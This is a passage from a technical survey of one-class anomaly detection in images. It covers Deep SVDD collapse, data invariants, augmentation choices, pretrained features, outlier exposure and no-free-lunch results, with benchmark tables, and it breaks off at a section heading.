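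An engineer can also design a kernel to give less weight to a particular attribute. On MVTec AD's images of wood, Ruff and colleagues found that a kernel density estimator scored 94.7% but reacted to the grain instead of the stains. They replaced its kernel with one that in effect blurs the images horizontally before comparing them, which weakens the grain. The score fell to 87%, which they consider a more realistic estimate of how the detector would do on new wood.

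### Deep SVDD and the constant map

Deep SVDD learns its features from the normal data. With φ for the network, c for the centre and Wˡ for the weights of layer l, it minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖².

The second term penalises large weights. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes the simplest route to hypersphere collapse, the degenerate solution that puts every image at the centre. If all the weights are zero, the network gives the same output c₀ for every image, and if c equals c₀, both terms are zero.

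The usual precautions remove the easy routes to a constant output. *One-Class Classification* (2021), a survey, lists the ones that the inventors of Deep SVDD recommended:

- Fix the centre in advance, because a network that can also move the centre finds a trivial solution.
- Leave out bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. With them, the last layer can output c while ignoring the image.
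- Avoid activation functions with bounded output, since a unit stuck at its limit works much like a bias.

*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) points out that one of these restrictions, removing the biases, may make the network learn worse features. Its method keeps the biases and also trains the network to learn random labels for the training images, which a network that maps every image to one point can't do. Other remedies for collapse include a reconstruction term, a frozen network and examples of anomalies. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still treats collapse as a concern, and also criticises Deep SVDD for setting its centre and radius by rules of thumb instead of optimising them.

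Preventing total collapse doesn't determine which differences between images survive. Consider a tiny network without biases whose output is

w₁ · position + w₂ · greenness + w₃ · crack length,

with the centre at 1. Normal bottles vary in position around zero, all have greenness 1, and all have crack length 0. The distance term is zero if w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, whatever the value of w₃, and the weight penalty then pushes w₃ to zero. This network flags a brown bottle and ignores a crack. If the engineer had instead recorded "intactness", with 1 for an intact bottle and 0 for a cracked one, a small weight penalty would split the weight about equally between greenness and intactness. The brown bottle and the cracked one would then both score about 0.25. The training bottles are the same in both cases.

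On its own, Deep SVDD was not very strong on photographs. In a comparison in *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), it averaged 64.8% AUROC when one class of CIFAR-10 was normal and the other nine were anomalies. It scored 75.9% with ships as the normal class and 50.8%, about chance, with birds.

### Properties that never vary in the training data

The tiny network based its alarms on greenness because every training bottle was green. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2021) formalizes this idea by defining an invariant as a function g of an image's features that is zero for every training image but not for every possible image. A test image is an anomaly if it breaks an invariant.

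Their example uses simple shapes. If every training image shows a white pentagon pointing the same way, a rotated pentagon is an anomaly. If the training images show white shapes with various numbers of sides, all at one orientation, a pentagon at that orientation is normal even if no pentagon appeared in training. Orientation counts because it did not vary in training and the list of features included it, even though nobody said that it matters.

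Doorenbos and colleagues prefer this definition to low density because density depends on how common something is. The Norwegian Lundehund is a rare breed, so it lies in a sparse region of a collection of dog photographs, but it is still a dog. The definition is less helpful for the conveyor belt, because all the training bottles stand in daylight, which makes daylight as much an invariant as greenness or an intact surface.

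Real features are noisy, so the team replaces exact invariants with soft ones, which are nearly zero on the training data, and computes the score

s² = Σₖ gₖ(f)² / eₖ,

where f is the image's feature vector and eₖ is the average of gₖ² over the training set. Suppose brightness has e = 0.01 and a feature for shape has e = 1. A bottle at dusk that deviates by 1 in brightness scores 100, while a can that deviates by 3 in shape scores only 9. If the invariants are restricted to linear functions, they turn out to be the principal components of the features, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. The score s is then exactly the Mahalanobis distance.

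Experiments support the emphasis on what stays constant. In four tests using subsets of the principal components, the team reached about the best detection with components covering 3% of the variance when it added the least variable first, compared with more than 80% when it added the most variable first. The team also ran 73 experiments on objects, defects, medical images and changes of style. MahaAD, which adds up Mahalanobis distances in several layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, had the best average of ten methods, at 86.8%. Other detectors did very well on one kind of anomaly and very poorly on another. CFlow, a normalizing flow on pretrained features, scored 95.7% on MVTec AD's defects but 6.6% at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

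The definition also leads Doorenbos and colleagues to object to Ahmed and Courville's tests with a held-out class. They argue that without labels, a collection of cats, ships and trucks has no invariant that an aeroplane breaks, so there is no basis for flagging the aeroplane. Both positions are reasonable, because Ahmed and Courville's detectors train with class labels, which supply the missing information.

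Linear invariants miss some regularities. If a factory makes bottles of many heights and widths that all hold the same volume, height times width squared is roughly constant, but this relationship is nonlinear. *Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) extends the method to such cases with a network similar to a normalizing flow. A more flexible network finds more invariants, including some that concern only the camera or the lighting.

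### Augmentations as a specification

An augmentation is an altered copy of a training image, for example a cropped, rotated or recoloured one. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give two altered copies of the same image similar features, and to give copies of different images dissimilar ones. For an image with features z, a copy z⁺ and a set of comparison images z′ that includes the copy, the loss is

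−log [exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ)],

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ a constant. Pulling a rotated copy towards the original tells the network that orientation is a nuisance. If it learns this perfectly, a bottle lying on its side has the same features as an upright one, and no score computed from those features can separate them.

CSI, the method of Tack and colleagues, instead treats copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as different images and pushes their features away from those of the original. It also trains the network to predict the rotation. At test time, the score combines similarity to the nearest training image, the length of the feature vector and the network's confidence about the rotation.

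The team tried several alterations both ways on CIFAR-10, with one class normal at a time. Without any of them, the AUROC was 87.9%.

| Alteration | Pulled towards the original | Pushed away from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled parts of the image | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Blanked-out rectangle | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 88.0% | 89.2% |

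The anomalies in this test are other kinds of object, and none were deliberately rotated. The gain from rotation therefore shows that features sensitive to orientation also help distinguish objects, perhaps because a network has to detect a horse's legs to determine which way up the horse is.

The standard recipe treats colour changes differently, pulling recoloured and grey copies towards the original. Leaving out the recolouring lowered the score to 78.8%, and leaving out the grey copies lowered it to 78.4%. Ignoring colour helps a detector tell horses from trucks, but it would make the detector worse for the recycler who wants an alarm for brown glass.

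Tack and colleagues offer a way to choose without seeing any anomalies. They train an ordinary contrastive network, measure how easily it distinguishes altered images from normal ones, and then train the detector to separate normal images from images altered in the way that stands out most. This alteration is rotation for CIFAR-10 and noise for a collection of textures. Rotation made detection worse on the textures, which have no right way up. Because the rule selects the alteration that changes normal images most, a detector at a recycling plant would treat toppled bottles as anomalies even if the plant crushes all the bottles anyway.

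Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, designed an alteration for factory defects. It cuts a small rectangle out of a normal image, sometimes rotates or recolours it, and pastes it back at a random place. A network learns to tell altered images from unaltered ones, and a Gaussian fitted to its features of normal images then provides the anomaly score. The team compared this task with two others:

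| What the network learns to recognise | Defects (MVTec AD) | Other objects (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 73.1% | 91.3% |
| A blanked-out rectangle | 71.3% | 60.2% |
| A pasted rectangle | 90.9% | 69.4% |

Rotation works better than pasting on objects but worse on defects. It did especially badly on screws, scoring 35.8%, because the screws in the dataset already lie at various angles. A version of CutPaste that also pastes long, thin strips reached 95.2% on the defects. Later detectors have passed 99% on the same defects, so these scores now matter mainly because the ranking of the two methods reverses between objects and defects.

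CutPaste trains a network on images with pasted rectangles, but this alteration seems to define anomalies more broadly, as breaks in the local pattern. Li and colleagues found that the network separates both pasted rectangles and real defects from normal images, although the two hardly overlap in a plot of the learned features. The network also detected artificial hearts and ellipses that it had not trained on. This definition would not cover a drinks can with a perfectly regular surface, because its pattern has no break.

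### What pretraining emphasises

Many detectors take their features from a network trained on a large general dataset. Li and colleagues found that EfficientNet, trained only on ImageNet, scored 94.5% on MVTec AD's defects, even though training on ImageNet's categories should favour semantic anomalies, because the network can discard differences within a category. Features from an earlier layer raised the score to 96.8%. Earlier layers keep more of the texture and local detail that the network later combines into objects, so the choice of layer affects which anomalies the detector finds.

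Further training on the CutPaste task made the features more sensitive to defects, at least for some products. With features from the last layer, the score for pills rose from 81.9% to 91.3%, but the score for screws did not improve. ImageNet features transfer less well to images that take expert knowledge to interpret. Doorenbos and colleagues found that MahaAD averaged 92.4% when the anomalies were other kinds of object but 75.7% on medical images.

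CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, used it without any training images. They compared each test image with two captions, "a photo of a" followed by the name of the normal class, and "a photo of something". If s₁ and s₂ are the image's similarities to these captions, the anomaly score is

exp(100 s₂) / (exp(100 s₁) + exp(100 s₂)).

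A picture with s₁ = 0.28 and s₂ = 0.25 scores about 0.05. This simple method achieved the best results at the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with one class treated as normal in each test. The class name indicates what is relevant, which the images alone can't do. But a cracked bottle also fits "a photo of a bottle", and captions seldom mention hairline cracks or a label's exact position.

A further weakness of tests with pretrained networks is that the networks may have already seen the kinds of objects later used as anomalies. Liznerski and colleagues acknowledge this but cite evidence from CLIP's developers that removing overlapping images made little difference on average.

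DINO, which researchers at Meta and Inria introduced in 2021, is trained without labels or captions. A student network receives a small crop of a photograph and learns to match the output of a teacher network that receives a larger crop. The crops also differ in colour and blur, so the training favours features that change little under these variations. Its successor, DINOv2, also trains the student to predict the features of hidden patches, which favours features that capture local detail. DINOv2 is therefore a natural choice for inspection, and the 2025 detector of Guo and colleagues reconstructs features from this family of networks.

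### Outlier exposure

Auxiliary images offer a more direct way to influence the result. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train a detector on normal data together with a large collection of other data. They minimise

E[L(normal example)] + λ E[L_OE(auxiliary example)],

where L is the original training loss and L_OE penalises the network for treating an auxiliary example as normal. For a classifier, L_OE is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The classifier then tends to be unsure about unfamiliar images, and this lack of confidence serves as the anomaly score.

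Using web photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary set raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on test anomalies from other collections. The method also helped density models, raising a PixelCNN++ model's AUROC from 15.8% to 75.8% for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

Liznerski and colleagues adapted the idea to one-class learning. Their network places normal images near the origin, with loss ‖φ(x)‖², and pushes auxiliary images away, with loss

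−log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)).

An auxiliary image at squared distance 4 from the origin has a loss of 0.02, one at 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and one at the origin has an infinite loss. Without auxiliary images, the method reduces to Deep SVDD with its centre at the origin. The auxiliary images prevent the network from collapsing to a constant map at the centre, because that map would have infinite loss. They also determine which differences the network has to keep.

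The auxiliary set plays the part of the reference distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues found several signs that the choice of set matters:

- Normal images with added noise did not teach a classifier to detect other anomalies, because it simply memorised the noise.
- Variety helped up to a point. With 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5%. With 30 classes it was 85.1%, and with 50 it was 85.3%.
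- When the team gave more weight to difficult outliers, the classifier got better at the hardest anomalies but slightly worse at detecting noise.

An auxiliary set defines anomalies more loosely than a list does, though. A network trained on house numbers, with natural photographs as outliers, got better at detecting emojis, which were in neither set. Liznerski and colleagues beat the best earlier results on ImageNet with only 256 random outliers, and reached 79.3% with a single well-chosen one. One image can't represent everything abnormal, so the network's inductive bias must determine what else it treats as an anomaly.

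That bias has limits, since the same team found that random web photographs were not very informative for MVTec AD. Almost any network can distinguish a bottle from a beach without using details of the glass surface, so training with beach photographs does little to make it sensitive to cracks. CutPaste's altered images are closer to normal ones, so the network must use local detail to tell them apart.

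### How detectors of 2025 and 2026 choose

Current detectors more often combine these ingredients than replace them. *BAAF* (McIntosh and Albu, 2026) describes several common designs. Some detectors learn to repair or recognise artificial damage, so whoever designs the damage largely chooses the anomalies. In others, a student network learns to imitate a pretrained teacher on normal images only, and a large difference between the two suggests an anomaly. Patch-based detectors such as PatchCore also rely on pretrained features. In the last two designs, a deviation can't raise the score if the pretrained features don't capture it.

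McIntosh and Albu also note that researchers still commonly assume anomalies are uniformly spread. That assumption means something different in pixels than in pretrained features, as with the furnace's two scales. The choice of what counts as an anomaly is more explicit in Nakata and colleagues' detector for logical rules, which uses a prompt requesting counts, colours and positions.

BAAF cleans a training set that contains unnoticed anomalies. It splits the images into groups and trains a separate copy of an existing detector on each group. Each copy then scores the images outside its own group. If most copies classify an image as anomalous, BAAF removes it, and a final detector trains on the remaining images. When anomalies made up 10% of the training data on MVTec AD, BAAF raised the AUROC of eight detectors by an average of 0.171.

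The copies use the same features as the final detector, so those features also determine which training images count as normal. For example, whether cleaning removes a photo of a bottle taken at dusk depends on how strongly the features respond to brightness.

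## Why richer representations do not settle the choice

If a detector misses cracks because its features ignore them, a larger network can add features for cracks without anyone having to choose them in advance, but the detector will then also respond to colour, shape and everything else the network represents. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) gives the example of bird photographs in which the anomalies are birds with very long beaks. Nobody knows beforehand that beak length matters, so a representation that includes it also includes species, pose, background and much else. Normal birds vary in all of these, and that variation can swamp the difference in beaks.

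### One unusual attribute among many

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) turn this idea into a theorem in *No Free Lunch*. In their model, a normal input has d attributes, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. An anomaly is the same except that one attribute has mean Δ instead of 0. The detector is given the exact density of normal inputs and flags inputs where that density is low, which are those far from the origin.

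For a normal input, the squared distance from the origin, ‖x‖², has mean d and variance 2d. For an anomaly, it has mean d + Δ² and variance 2d + 4Δ². (One formula in the paper misprints this mean as 2d + Δ², but the calculation uses the correct value.) Extra attributes widen the spread of both distributions, while the difference between their means stays at Δ². If the threshold is d + y√(2d), where y sets the false-alarm rate, then for large d

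true positive rate − false positive rate ≈ Δ² φ(y) / √(2d),

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve. Four times as many attributes halve the gap. In the limit, the detector flags anomalies no more often than normal inputs.

The next table gives the share of anomalies caught when Δ = 3 and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The middle column uses the exact distribution of ‖x‖². The paper's normal approximation would give 18% instead of 16% for 100 attributes. The last column is for a detector that flags an input if any single attribute is extreme. The theorem does not cover this detector.

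| Number of attributes, d | Density detector | Separate check of each attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 10 | 49% | 60% |
| 100 | 16% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | 11% |

Separate checks lose sensitivity as attributes are added because each check needs a stricter limit to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%. With 100 attributes, the limit rises from 1.96 to 3.47 standard deviations. Separate checks still lose sensitivity more slowly than the density detector, and the difference is large for stronger anomalies. With 10,000 attributes and Δ = 6, separate checks catch 93% of anomalies, while the density detector catches 8%. The 1/√d rate therefore applies to density scoring in this model, and other detectors can do better.

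But separate checks work well only if the unusual attribute is one of the coordinates. If a representation spreads the effect of a crack thinly over hundreds of coordinates, the density detector works better. An inspector who knows that only crack length matters can check it alone and catch 85% of anomalies, however many other attributes there are. Flagging only unusually long cracks raises this to 91%.

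The theorem also assumes that the added attributes are unaffected by the anomaly. Suppose instead that an anomaly shifts every attribute by 0.3. With 100 attributes, the density detector catches 16% of these anomalies, the same as for a shift of 3 in one attribute. With 10,000, it catches nearly all. A richer representation can therefore improve detection if the anomalies affect enough of its new features. This may be why general-purpose features sometimes work well without guidance. Hoshen reports that a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an input by its distance to the closest normal examples, distinguished virus proteins from human ones with an AUROC of 98.7%. It used features from a network pretrained on a very large protein dataset.

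Reiss and colleagues expect their principle to hold for more complicated distributions but leave this for future work. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a no-free-lunch theorem that does not require Gaussian data. Under this theorem, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough when the learner's assumptions allow nearly all the normal probability to fall on one group of regions and nearly all the anomalous probability on another, for any two separate groups from an arbitrarily large family. But the theorem concerns what a learner can infer from finite data, so it does not establish that adding features makes a detector worse.

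### Features that contain the answer

Reiss and colleagues found the predicted rise and fall in Pima, a small medical dataset that records eight attributes of each patient, including glucose, insulin and age. They trained a nearest-neighbour detector on healthy patients and tested whether it flagged patients with diabetes, adding the attributes one at a time in order of relevance. The AUROC rose until the detector had four attributes and fell with each one after that. Ordering the attributes by relevance requires knowledge about diabetes that records of healthy patients do not supply.

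They then tested image features on one attribute at a time. For example, happy faces might be normal and all other expressions anomalous. They scored each test image in two ways from the same features. The first was a nearest-neighbour detector that had only normal images. The second was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both normal and anomalous images. These are the AUROCs with features from DINO:

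| Attribute that defines the anomaly | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Camera elevation above the car | 77.4% | 83.7% |
| Identity of a face | 100% | 100% |
| Facial expression | 60.0% | 89.2% |
| Hair colour | 58.5% | 87.1% |
| Beard style | 60.6% | 94.2% |

The first three rows use computer models of cars and a set of studio portraits. The expressions also come from the portraits, and the hair and beards from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Nearest neighbours do best on car models and people's identities, as one might expect when pretraining favours the identity of objects.

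The gap between the columns shows that the features contain information about beards that the distances barely reflect. A beard changes some features, but pose, background and lighting change many others, and the nearest-neighbour detector's distances include all of them. The toy model produces a similar gap. With 100 attributes and Δ = 3, the density detector has an AUROC of about 0.67, but a classifier given the relevant attribute and the direction of the shift reaches 0.98.

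A large gap does not mean that a better one-class learner could match the probe. The probe trained on many examples of the same kinds of anomaly that appeared in the test, so it measures what the features contain. Its score is not a strict upper limit. With features from CSI, the contrastive method that treats rotated copies as different images, nearest neighbours scored 91.7% on car models and the probe scored 86.5%. On facial expressions, the probe scored 66.0% with CSI's features, which suggests that they hold little of the relevant information.

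A few labels may not close the gap. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) trained a linear probe on features from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, using a median of ten labelled anomalies per category. Over 40 categories of mostly industrial images, the probe averaged 0.787, while PatchCore averaged 0.872 with the same network. The comparison is not entirely even, because the probe received features averaged over the whole image, which can dilute a small defect, while PatchCore compared individual patches.

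The gap can also come from a mistake in the test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a supervised classifier separated office memos perfectly from other documents, but the best unsupervised detector reached only 0.634. The test counted memos as anomalies, but the detectors' normal training data also contained memos. After Balachandran removed those memos and retrained the network, the best detector reached 0.937.

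Across 19 settings without this error, the gap between supervised and unsupervised scores varied widely. It was 0.001 when CIFAR-10 images were normal and house numbers were anomalies, usually between 0.02 and 0.10 for anomalies closer to the normal data, and 0.29 for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the gap grows as anomalies get closer to normal data, with a correlation of −0.79 between distance and gap. Balachandran retracted this claim because the distance measure was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035.

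### Guidance toward the wrong attribute

If irrelevant features are the problem, a user can name the relevant attribute. Reiss and colleagues tested a guided detector that fine-tunes a pretrained network, using only normal images, to classify them by one attribute, such as car model. In this test one value of the attribute was anomalous and all the others were normal, which is harder than the previous test because the normal images vary more.

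The team also guided the detector toward the wrong attribute. The table gives AUROCs for nearest neighbours, with the misleading attribute in brackets:

| Attribute that defines the anomaly | Correct guidance | Wrong guidance | Best of four unguided methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car model | 96.8% | 67.1% (camera direction) | 87.9% |
| Camera elevation | 69.1% | 55.6% (camera direction) | 67.6% |
| Identity of a face | 99.9% | 72.8% (head angle) | 99.3% |
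| Facial expression | 70.8% | 55.3% (identity) | 54.8% |
| Beard style | 71.7% | 64.9% (hair style) | 63.1% |

Wrong guidance was always worse than correct guidance. For car models and faces, it was also much worse than no guidance, because the unguided features already handled these attributes well. For expressions and beards, the unguided features did so poorly that wrong guidance did not make the results worse.

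After wrong guidance on car models, a linear probe still scored 98.0%, so the fine-tuned network had kept most of the information about the car model, but the distances now depended more on camera direction. Even with correct guidance, the scores for expression and beard style were only around 71%, although probes on the guided features scored 97.9% and 95.5%. Naming an attribute helps, but it does not remove every other source of variation from the features. Methods such as Red PANDA instead remove attributes that a user names as nuisances.

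### Missing features and irrelevant features

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examine a related problem in detectors built on classifiers. A network trained to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog, and may confidently classify a dog as a truck. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a detector based on such a network tests whether the network's features or predictions are unusual, which is different from testing whether the input comes from another distribution.

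To measure the consequences, they took four networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and tested them on three sets of outliers: ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of other classes, Textures, which shows surface patterns, and iNaturalist, which shows plants and animals. For each network and outlier set they compared three scores:

- the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on all features, measured to the nearest class mean;
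- the best AUROC of the same distance after reducing the features to 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components computed from both ImageNet and the outliers;
- the AUROC of an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled features from both sources.

If these scores were, hypothetically, 70%, 82% and 88%, Li and colleagues would attribute the 12 points between the first two to irrelevant features, because dropping those features raises the score. They would attribute the 12 points between 88% and 100% to indistinguishable features, because even the oracle cannot separate those outliers from normal images. The remaining 6 points have other causes.

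Selecting components raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap to the oracle. But the best components for one outlier set did not suit the others. The 32 components that helped a transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it significantly worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. Someone who does not know which outliers will appear therefore cannot rely on one fixed set of components.

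A smaller experiment illustrates indistinguishable features. The team trained a network on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When dogs appeared as outliers, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537. Li and colleagues call such errors irreducible, which is too strong if they mean that no detector could separate the images. The oracle is linear and uses only the layer before the classifier's output, so a nonlinear detector or one that uses an earlier layer might still separate them.

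If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help a classifier distinguish diseases. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that when all the training data come from one domain, an idealized form of training that keeps only information useful for the labels produces features with no information about the domain. Such a classifier could fail to detect that a photograph is not an X-ray.

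The classifier's confidence is no more reliable as a score. Li and colleagues found that classifiers are uncertain about ImageNet photographs containing several kinds of object, though these photographs are normal. Confidence separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about striped textures as about normal images. With BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the threshold that accepted 95% of normal sentence pairs also accepted about 95% of pairs from a different dataset, which is no better than chance.

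Bayesian methods score an input using the uncertainty about a network's parameters, which should be high for unfamiliar inputs. More normal data can make this score less useful. In a test with three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as the training set grew. With enough normal data, little uncertainty about the parameters remains to reveal an outlier.

These results apply only partly to one-class learning. The findings on confidence do not carry over, because a one-class learner does not choose between classes. But if its features come from a classifier, they can lack the relevant information in the same way. A one-class learner also has to weight its features without examples of anomalies.

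### Density models that fit better and detect worse

A more accurate density model may not help either, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Normal data follow a bell curve with mean 0, outliers follow one with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The model is also a bell curve with standard deviation 1, but its mean μ can vary. When μ = 0, the model fits the normal data perfectly, and its density detects outliers with an AUROC of 0.855. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the normal data increasingly badly, but its AUROC rises to 0.921. The accurate model does worse because it also flags unusually low values, and outliers are seldom low.

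The same conflict appeared in image features. The team fitted a Gaussian to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As they did so, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved even though the fit to normal data steadily worsened.

Balachandran found that a similar change improved detection in most of the settings tested, by up to 0.08. The features in that study record how a network responds when parts of it are switched off, and 86% to 94% of the difference between normal data and anomalies lay in the most variable tenth of the directions. Balachandran explains that the Mahalanobis distance magnifies the least variable directions, which mostly added noise. Doorenbos and colleagues had found that the least variable directions were the most useful in their features, so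 neither weighting is right for every combination of features and anomalies.

Generative models of images gave mixed results too. Li and colleagues trained normalizing flows of several sizes on celebrity faces and tested them on CIFAR-10 images. As the flows fitted the faces better, detection first improved and then declined. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on Textures. It often restored noisy texture images accurately, although it had never trained on them.

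Li and colleagues also describe how a perfect model can be too detailed. If normal data contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and dogs and cats are equally common overall, then each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model of breeds therefore makes every dog look far more anomalous than any cat. That difference is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals, who would do better with a model with only the categories "dog" and "cat". But a breeder looking for unusual dogs would need the detail.

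### Training on outliers has a price

Reiss and colleagues point out that outlier exposure avoids the problem of irrelevant features, because a network trained on examples of outliers can learn which features to ignore. But what it learns depends on the examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It handled bottles and cans well, because they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

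They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about a large set of other photographs, which served as outliers. This improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently collected images of the classes it knew.

Outliers used in training can also harm a one-class learner, even though it has no classification accuracy to lose. If they include many dark photographs, the learner may flag darkness itself and raise a false alarm on a normal bottle photographed at dusk.

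### What larger networks have changed

Scale helps in many tests. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, the largest being DINOv2's ViT-G, pretrained on internet-scale data. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, confidence scores from a ResNet-50 also accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images, compared with 56% for ViT-G. But even with ViT-G, the oracle's error on these outliers was over 5%, and the best practical detector performed much worse than the oracle. Selecting features with knowledge of the outliers closed much of that gap, so irrelevant features were still a problem at that scale.

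The strongest evidence that scale helps comes from Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They compared two detectors across 59 combinations of network and task, using only unlabelled normal data. One measured the Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean, and the other used a small diffusion model to examine the local shape of the distribution. With weaker networks, which detector did better depended on the dataset. As the networks improved, up to the large version of DINOv3 for images and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for text, both detectors improved and the difference nearly vanished. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as anomalies, the diffusion-based detector reached 94.3% on DINOv3 features, close to earlier results that had required fine-tuning with labels.

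This contradicts the simple prediction that larger representations must detect worse, but it fits the version of the toy model in which new features also respond to the anomalies. A network that learns more about objects may gain many features that distinguish a new class from the known ones. Barkley and colleagues tested new classes, new datasets and new kinds of text, but did not vary which attribute of the same images counted as relevant. The beard and expression tests did vary this, but with networks that are now old. The newer results do not show how DINOv3 would do on those tests.

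On industrial defects, the benefit of scale seems to level off. Guo and colleagues found that a network's accuracy on ImageNet closely predicted how well their detector did on MVTec AD (R² = 0.91). But nearly all the networks already scored above 98%, and the small, medium and large versions of DINOv3 reached 99.50%, 99.82% and 99.85%. Some larger networks brought no gain at all:

- *ReFP-AD* (2026) replaced DINOv2's largest network, which gives 1,536 numbers per patch, with the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3, which gives 4,096. The AUROC fell slightly, from 98.6% to 98.2% on MVTec AD and from 97.3% to 96.8% on VisA, another collection of industrial images.
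- *SubspaceAD* (2026) made the same replacement for detection from a few normal images and found no improvement.
- *Spatial Autoregressive Modeling of DINOv3 Embeddings for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) went from the small DINOv3 to the seven-billion-parameter one on brain scans, and the AUROC moved from 98.44% to 98.38%.

These small declines are weak evidence for the theorem, because the networks differ in more than the number of features and most scores were already near the maximum. Harder data leave more room for improvement. On battery electrodes, *LIBAD* (2026) found that DINOv3 beat DINOv2 and the original DINO with all four detectors it tested. Replacing the original DINO cut one detector's false-positive rate from 75.0% to 59.5% at a true-positive rate of 95%, an improvement but still a poor result for a factory.

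New classes remain difficult to detect when they closely resemble normal ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 mislabeled images from ImageNet's validation set that belonged to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a striped fish, labeled as an electric ray. As in Ahmed and Courville's tests with a held-out class, the outliers come from the same collection as the normal images. The team set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images. Among detectors on networks trained with ImageNet labels, the best used the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 and accepted 64.4% of the outliers. Every combination of network and detector the team tried accepted at least 51%. These images had already misled human annotators, so they are harder than typical new classes.

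A representation can work well for detecting one kind of deviation and fail for another. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested a pretrained network on eight datasets that each cover a single domain. At the same kind of threshold, its features let through 1.09% of outliers from outside the domain but 81.21% of those from new classes within it.

De Santis and colleagues looked for irrelevant features in a current one-class learner, PatchCore with the large version of DINOv3. They took the difference between each image patch and its nearest normal patch. They then broke these differences into 64 features per category using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each signal with a few active components. GPT-5.6 Sol examined example images for each feature and, on average, labelled about 41 of the 64 as distractors, such as glare on a can, and 22 as signs of real anomalies.

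Removing the distractors raised the average AUROC over 40 categories from 0.872 to 0.881, and amplifying the anomaly features as well raised it to 0.886. Removing the same number of random features left it at 0.872. The gain may be modest because distractors cause only part of the error, or because the labels and the decomposition are imperfect. The method also needed some labelled anomalies, so it is no longer purely one-class.

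The changes helped more when the test photos were taken under different conditions from the training photos. On a benchmark that varies lighting, pose and background, the average rose from 0.607 to 0.660. Circuit boards were the worst case; PatchCore scored 0.893 on them under the original conditions but 0.394 under the new ones, so it usually ranked defective boards as more normal than intact ones. Suppressing distractors and amplifying anomaly features raised the score to 0.521, about what chance would give.

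## Shortcut learning without labels

PatchCore's failure on circuit boards photographed under new conditions resembles the failure of an image classifier that has learned a shortcut. A shortcut is a decision rule that succeeds on the usual test data but relies on a feature other than the intended one. This definition is hard to apply to a one-class learner, because normal examples alone do not show which deviations it is intended to find.

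### Stars and moons

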